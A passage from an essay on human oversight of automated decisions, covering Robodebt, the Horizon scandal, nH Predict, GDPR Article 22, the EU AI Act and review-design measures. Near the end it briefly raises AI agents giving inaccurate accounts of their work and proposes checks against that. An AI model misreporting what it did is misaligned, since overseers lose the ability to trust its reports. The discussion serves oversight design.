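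An appeal process also corrects only the decisions that people appeal. Potter cites figures showing that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. They did not appeal the other 2.8 million or so refusals. Many of these may have been correct, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

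The same problem affects the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The lawsuit alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those reversals would be a good reason to investigate the other 9,980 refusals, but not to conclude that 90% of them were wrong.

Losing appeals doesn't necessarily change an insurer's behaviour either. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, a 2026 letter from two senators about new findings by the health department's inspector general, reports that Humana, another large insurer, refused 6.3% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2022 and 13.5% by June 2024. Almost all of the later refusals were overturned. Refusing care still saves an insurer money if enough patients don't appeal.

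The schemes that ended did so when someone brought many complaints together. The 555 subpostmasters could show that their losses had a common cause, although the Post Office had told many of them that nobody else was having trouble. Amato's case was only about her own debt, but it was in a court whose view the government couldn't ignore, and a class action was already under way. Journalists and campaigners also helped people learn that others had received the same letters.

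### What could be undone

Governments can stop a scheme much faster than they can repair its effects. Australia stopped relying on income averaging within days of announcing the change, and later repaid more than $700 million. Repayment could not make up for all the harm, and the royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Compensation for people harmed by Horizon has been slow. In *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025), the chair, Sir Wyn Williams, made 19 urgent recommendations, including that the government and the Post Office agree on what "full and fair" compensation meant. This came more than five years after the High Court's ruling. The summary of the first volume of the inquiry's report (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025) describes bankruptcy, serious illness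 and addiction among the people affected. *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* (BBC News) reports that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and that more than 13 may have killed themselves.

The three public cases suggest that a society can automate official decisions without immediately losing control of them. Courts overturned the policies, and ministers had to answer for them. But Kulveit and colleagues expect losses to become irreversible only once institutions no longer need people, and none of these institutions had reached that point. Robodebt was also easy to switch off because only a forecast of savings depended on it. Horizon was harder to switch off because every branch used it and admitting its faults would cast doubt on hundreds of convictions. A ministry could have similar difficulty switching off its software if it had dismissed the staff who could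 do the work without it.

### When the system is usually right

A more accurate system would harm fewer people, but those people would have more trouble being believed. Suppose that half of the people a system treats wrongly complain, along with 5% of those it treats correctly. As the system makes fewer errors, a smaller share of the complaints will be justified, so people reviewing them will have less reason to believe any one complaint.

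| Share of decisions that are wrong | People wronged | Justified complaints | Unjustified complaints | Share of complaints that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 71% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 49,750 | 5% |

A journalist who looked into ten complaints about the worse system would probably find seven injustices. Ten complaints about the better one might well contain none, and the journalist could reasonably drop the story. The better system is a great improvement because it wrongs 195,000 fewer people, but the 5,000 it still wrongs would depend on somebody examining their cases individually. Lawyers and reporters have little reason to do that when most complaints turn out to be mistaken.

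Errors may also be harder to prove when a system is more capable. A recipient could disprove a Robodebt debt with payslips and a calculator. A patient has no such simple check on an AI agent that has read their whole medical history and recommended ending treatment. Robodebt also applied one formula to everybody, so a single ruling could cover hundreds of thousands of debts. An agent that weighs each file differently might make thousands of mistakes with no common cause for a court to rule on.

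The nH Predict case suggests a way to challenge automated decisions without explaining how the model reached its estimates. In its *Order* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to make UnitedHealth hand over the tool's data, rules and source code. It did order the company to disclose the tool's purpose, including whether the designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, along with information about staff incentives and the work of the company's AI Review Board. The plaintiffs can therefore still try to prove that the company broke its promise of a human decision. The same argument could work just as well against a much more advanced system, but only where somebody has made such a promise. If the contract had said that software would decide, the argument would fail however bad the decisions were.

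Other insurers, including Humana, also used naviHealth's services. A fault in a shared tool could harm more people at once, but it could also leave a clearer pattern in the data. Investigators can find such a pattern only if they can see the records. The Senate inquiry collected more than 280,000 pages from three insurers, and the Australian government gave the royal commission over 958,000 documents. AI could help lawyers and inspectors read that much material, but it can't help with documents that an organisation refuses to release.

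### The cases nobody investigates

Governments set up inquiries into disasters, so inquiry reports can't show how often automated decisions go wrong. Faults that an agency fixes quickly, or that nobody detects, don't lead to an inquiry. All three public schemes were eventually exposed, which is weak evidence that such schemes usually are, because we wouldn't know about the others. The reports are better evidence of how correction fails, since they draw on internal documents and sworn testimony that outsiders rarely see.

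Checking decisions at random would avoid much of the bias that comes from checking only those people complain about. An inspector who redid 1,000 randomly chosen decisions by a system with a 0.5% error rate would expect to find about five mistakes. That is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate but too few to show whether the mistakes affected one group in particular, so the inspector would also need larger samples of decisions about people likely to be at risk.

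Another option is to compare all the organisations that do the same work. The inspector general found that Humana refused 72% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, while 16 smaller insurers refused 41% on average. Humana's patients may have had weaker cases, and the inspector general couldn't explain the gap. But the comparison identifies an insurer worth investigating, even if no patient has hired a lawyer.

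## Whether law and design can keep human control real

Courts and inquiries took years to stop Robodebt and clear the subpostmasters. Many lawmakers hope to prevent such harm by requiring a person to oversee automated decisions from the start. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks this requirement can make matters worse. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. These policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, and Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't.

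Green argues that a rule people can't carry out also makes faulty algorithms look legitimate. An agency can adopt a tool that would otherwise seem too unreliable or controversial, because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes. If the person misses one, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility. Something like this happened in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult the COMPAS risk tool at sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence and came with written warnings. The court did not ask for evidence that judges who read the warnings use the score any better.

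Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification democratically. Under such a rule, Australia's government would have had to defend income averaging in public in 2015, a year after its own lawyers doubted it was lawful. Poland's government might have tried its scoring system in a few job centres first and found that clerks had no time to question it.

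The burden in Green's proposal is one-sided if officials who decide without an algorithm don't have to meet it too. Most of the bail judges in Angelova's study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so a long approval process could leave defendants with the less accurate decision-maker. An agency could address this by testing people alone, the algorithm alone and the two together, then justifying its choice. The proposal also covers only governments, so it would not help a warehouse picker.

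### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has limited automated decisions since 2018. Article 22, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

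The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company could have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, who asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted the data, and said that the bank had made the decision.

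The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A poor SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court also worried about a gap in protection because, as TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* explains, SCHUFA would otherwise have had no duty to explain the logic of the score, and the bank could not have explained it. The ruling treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the applicant never objects, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* But the ruling did not ban credit scoring. The case went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed it.

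The ruling comes close to treating subordination as a legal question, because its test is how people use the score, not who signs the refusal. It sets no threshold for how much reliance is too much. A lender that refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with poor scores clearly draws strongly on them, but the answer is less certain for one that refuses 80. A lender may also agree with the score so often because the score is accurate. Applicants should still get an explanation, because those whom an accurate score misjudges need one just as much. A more serious problem is that a lender could overturn a few refusals for show, which would reduce its apparent reliance on the score without improving its decisions.

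Britain has since replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR with four new articles, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. These test for "meaningful human involvement" in a decision, which makes nominal oversight easier to challenge, but they also permit more kinds of fully automated decision than Article 22 did.

### What the AI Act requires of reviewers

The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating the oversight itself. It covers systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used for hiring, managing workers, scoring credit and deciding on public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires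 the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer must have. The benefits office that gives its reviewer 160 files a day could train the reviewer, install a stop button and grant full authority to override, and still allow only 3 minutes per file. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time, but the text does not settle this. Reviewers who are aware of automation bias may also still fall into it, as the doctors did when planted errors misled them after a 20-hour course on AI. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that oversight rules in general list what reviewers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

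An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act also misses some of the software that has done the most damage. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that it doesn't cover management tools that fall outside its definition of AI. That definition excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so Poland's points formula, Robodebt's averaging and Horizon's accounts would probably fall outside Article 14. The GDPR could still apply to such systems, because it covers automated processing of personal data whether or not it involves AI.

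### Rights for people who work through apps

The Platform Work Directive covers the automated systems that apps use to monitor workers or make decisions about them, whether or not those systems meet a definition of AI. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee these systems and give them the authority to override decisions. They may not dismiss or punish an overseer for overriding one, a protection that would have helped the Polish clerks who feared trouble with their supervisors. Only a person may decide to suspend a worker or close their account. The platform must give the worker written reasons for such a decision and reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review.

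Only four of the 27 EU countries put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by the day before the deadline (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

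About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. A directive binds governments, so a courier in one of the 23 countries that have not yet put it into national law generally can't enforce it against a private company. These countries risk fines for being late, but the fines would not compensate a courier who lost an account in the meantime.

In Germany, the upper house of parliament asked the government for a draft law before the deadline and suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a ban on subcontracting this work. A courier's right to a human review would be much less useful if the courier's legal employer were a small firm with no control over the app.

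Most people under algorithmic management have ordinary jobs, which the directive does not cover. The European Commission plans to cover them in a Quality Jobs Act. It had not adopted a proposal by the end of November 2026, but the commissioner responsible hoped it would in early December. National governments and the European Parliament would then have to agree on the law. Aloisi and De Stefano want it to guarantee independent human review, require employers to suspend harmful systems and hold them responsible for software they buy from others. They point out that a system can comply with every data protection rule and still set unreasonable targets.

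### Deciding before the software does

The law can give reviewers authority, but the design of their work affects whether they use it well. Mitchell and colleagues propose many changes for people who supervise AI agents. Several add "strategic friction", which is extra effort at points where people tend to approve without thinking.

The simplest measure is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the software's. This prevents the software's answer from anchoring theirs and leaves a record of their independent judgement. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who used an AI tool to help them look for abnormalities in animal X-rays. Those who had to give a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so the measure made them more independent but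 no better at choosing when to disagree. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Giving a provisional answer did not make the task take longer.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, reports a larger online experiment that compared this measure with slower interfaces. In it, 199 people made decisions about the nutritional content of meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, so a bored or exhausted reviewer might gain less.

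A company that chooses software by user satisfaction would therefore tend to remove the friction that works. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. One of their proposals may be easier to accept because it lets users choose whether and when to see the AI's output. People in a hurry may still look at it immediately.

Delaying the score adds less time than it seems if people can read the case while they wait. Waiting 30 seconds on each of 160 files would take 80 minutes of an eight-hour day. But if the reviewer would have spent those 30 seconds reading the file anyway, the delay adds no time and only changes the order of the work.

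A reviewer can't do an AI agent's 20-hour task first to get an independent answer, but could write down beforehand what a good result would contain and which mistakes would matter most. Mitchell and colleagues suggest limiting what an agent may do without approval, having other software check whatever doesn't need judgement, and grouping related changes into a single review. They would also have the agent ask the reviewer, before a risky step, what evidence would change their mind. Reviewers may pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones. For example, users of Anthropic's coding agent reject its plans far more often than its requests for permission, although the plans may have had more wrong with them.

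### Giving reasons for agreeing

Offices that require a written reason for overriding the software could also require one for accepting its recommendation. Suppose the software recommends refusing benefits in 24 of the reviewer's 160 files, and the reviewer spends two minutes writing an explanation for each of those 24, whether or not they accept the refusal. The explanations take 48 minutes and leave 2.7 minutes to read each file. The reviewer has less reading time than someone who accepts every score without explanation, but disagreeing no longer takes an extra 20 minutes.

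*Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, gives some support to this idea. In the experiment, people carried out a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors than the others. Filling in a form does not by itself make a reviewer accountable, though. A reviewer in a hurry could paste the same sentence into every file or have an AI model write the reasons. Green calls for tests of whether written reasons and training improve oversight, and agencies could run these tests before making either compulsory.

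Recorded reasons also make audits easier. An audit that examines only overrides cannot find the mistakes that the reviewer and the software both made. Suppose a reviewer overrides 20 of the software's 1,000 decisions and accepts the other 980. An auditor who checks 100 of the acceptances at random and finds six wrong can estimate that about 59 of the 980 are wrong, though the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 120. If the auditor also knows what the reviewer thought before seeing the score, the auditor can tell how often the reviewer abandoned a correct answer after seeing it.

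### Rotation and practice without AI

People watch a machine less carefully when they seldom have to step in, as Bainbridge worried in 1983. Giving the task back to them for a while can help. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Participants in a flight simulation watched an automated engine display while doing two other tasks, and at first they missed most of the automation's failures. Some groups then did the engine task themselves for 10 minutes. When the automation resumed, they noticed significantly more failures than people who had only watched.

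Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the improvement probably came from better attention. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' proposal to rotate people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI. They also recommend enforced breaks, and shared shifts for long or risky tasks. The experiment doesn't show how long the benefit would last in a normal job or how often people would need to take over.

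Keeping a skill for years probably takes regular practice. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow it. The European society for endoscopy, the field that includes colonoscopy, has since recommended that doctors learn the basic procedures before using AI, and that their training teach them not to rely on it alone (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2026, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*). It also recommends that hospitals monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce the software. At least 90% of voters agreed with each of the first four of the six statements, but the statements relied on expert opinion because there were too few prospective studies. The society could not say when in their training doctors should start using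 AI.

The hospital would also need to do some examinations without the software to find out whether doctors had lost skill. If the software raises adenoma detection by five percentage points, switching it off for 50 of every 1,000 patients would mean missing adenomas in two or three more of those 50. Testing doctors on recorded videos would avoid this harm, but they may concentrate harder on a test than during routine examinations.

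### Planted mistakes

Secretly adding known mistakes to the work people check can improve their attention as well as measure it, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer whose software is wrong once in 100 files has much the same problem. Planted mistakes make errors less rare, and airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to the X-rays that security staff examine.

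If a reviewer misses a planted test case, Mitchell and colleagues would treat that as a signal that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They would also test the agent, for instance by asking it to summarise a deleted file and checking whether it reports that it can't. Auditors could also compare an agent's account of its work with the raw record of what it did.

These measures could easily become another form of algorithmic management. To check whether reviewers are still paying attention, an employer has to record how long they spend on each file, how often they disagree and which planted mistakes they miss. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the employer could reuse these records to judge performance, and that people may start working to improve their scores instead of reviewing carefully. A reviewer scored on reading time can leave a file open without reading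 it. A union agreement could restrict the records to improving the review process, but reviewers would still be monitored.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend dropping productivity targets that discourage careful review, and not assigning review to anyone who benefits when the output is approved. These changes may matter more than any interface, but they are also the ones employers are least likely to make voluntarily, because they reduce the savings the software was supposed to provide.

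### Consulting the people who will use it

Workers often know where a new system will go wrong before the company installs it. The picker, for example, could have told the designers about broken jars. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, which found that when firms consulted workers about new technology, they kept the productivity gains and improved job quality. If that holds more widely, employers could have both efficient software and better jobs.

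The result supports the view that the effects of software depend partly on how employers introduce it, but it comes from only three firms, all in Germany, where workers have unusual rights. A works council, an elected body that represents a company's staff, must agree before the employer installs technology that can monitor them. Managers may listen more carefully to people who can delay a project. Better job quality also doesn't necessarily mean more discretion, since a worker may gain a fairer schedule but no more say over how to do the task.

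Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before it arrives gives them no real influence, and that unions should be able to bargain over whether and how a company introduces it. The German experiment is not evidence for giving unions this power, because it tested consultation, which does not require workers' agreement. Bargaining would be more useful than consultation for protecting a reviewer's time, because an employer can reduce that time after consultation ends.

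### Which decisions are worth slowing down

Friction can make decisions less accurate as well as slower. Suppose a reviewer catches 20% of an algorithm's mistakes and wrongly rejects 1% of its correct answers, and that these figures rise to 50% and 5% when the reviewer has to decide before seeing the algorithm's answer. The radiologists similarly became more willing to disagree with both good and bad advice.

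| Algorithm's errors per 1,000 | Errors left after ordinary review | Errors left when the reviewer decides first |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 168 | 140 |
| 100 | 89 | 95 |
| 20 | 26 | 59 |

With these figures, deciding first helps only if the algorithm is wrong more than about 12% of the time. An office that introduced it everywhere would make better decisions with its least accurate system but worse ones with its most accurate. Real reviewers will have different figures, so Green's demand for evidence makes sense for safeguards as well as algorithms.

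Wrongly stopping someone's benefits usually does more harm than wrongly paying them for another month, so the office could require an independent first decision only where the software recommends a refusal. If each decision takes 10 minutes and the software recommends refusing 150 of 1,000 applications, reviewing only those 150 would take 25 hours, compared with about 167 hours for all 1,000. The reviewer would not catch people whom the software wrongly approved, but a later check could find some of them. The office would have to hide the score from the reviewer and mix in some approvals so that the reviewer could not guess the software's recommendation.

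Slowing reviewers down is easiest to justify where a mistake is serious and hard to reverse, and where the reviewer can learn something the software doesn't know. Closing a courier's account, ending a patient's nursing care and jailing a defendant all meet the first condition, but they meet the second only if somebody speaks to the courier, examines the patient or hears the defendant. If the reviewer sees only the same data as a more accurate system, making them think for longer may delay a mistake without preventing it. Spending that time on appeals could do more good, because the affected person can supply information missing from the file.

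Random audits and a quick way to correct errors are probably enough for routine decisions that people can easily reverse, such as which shelf a picker visits next. Competition may still push firms to cut review time for serious decisions, as it pushes delivery firms to raise quotas, and the AI Act sets no minimum review time to stop them.
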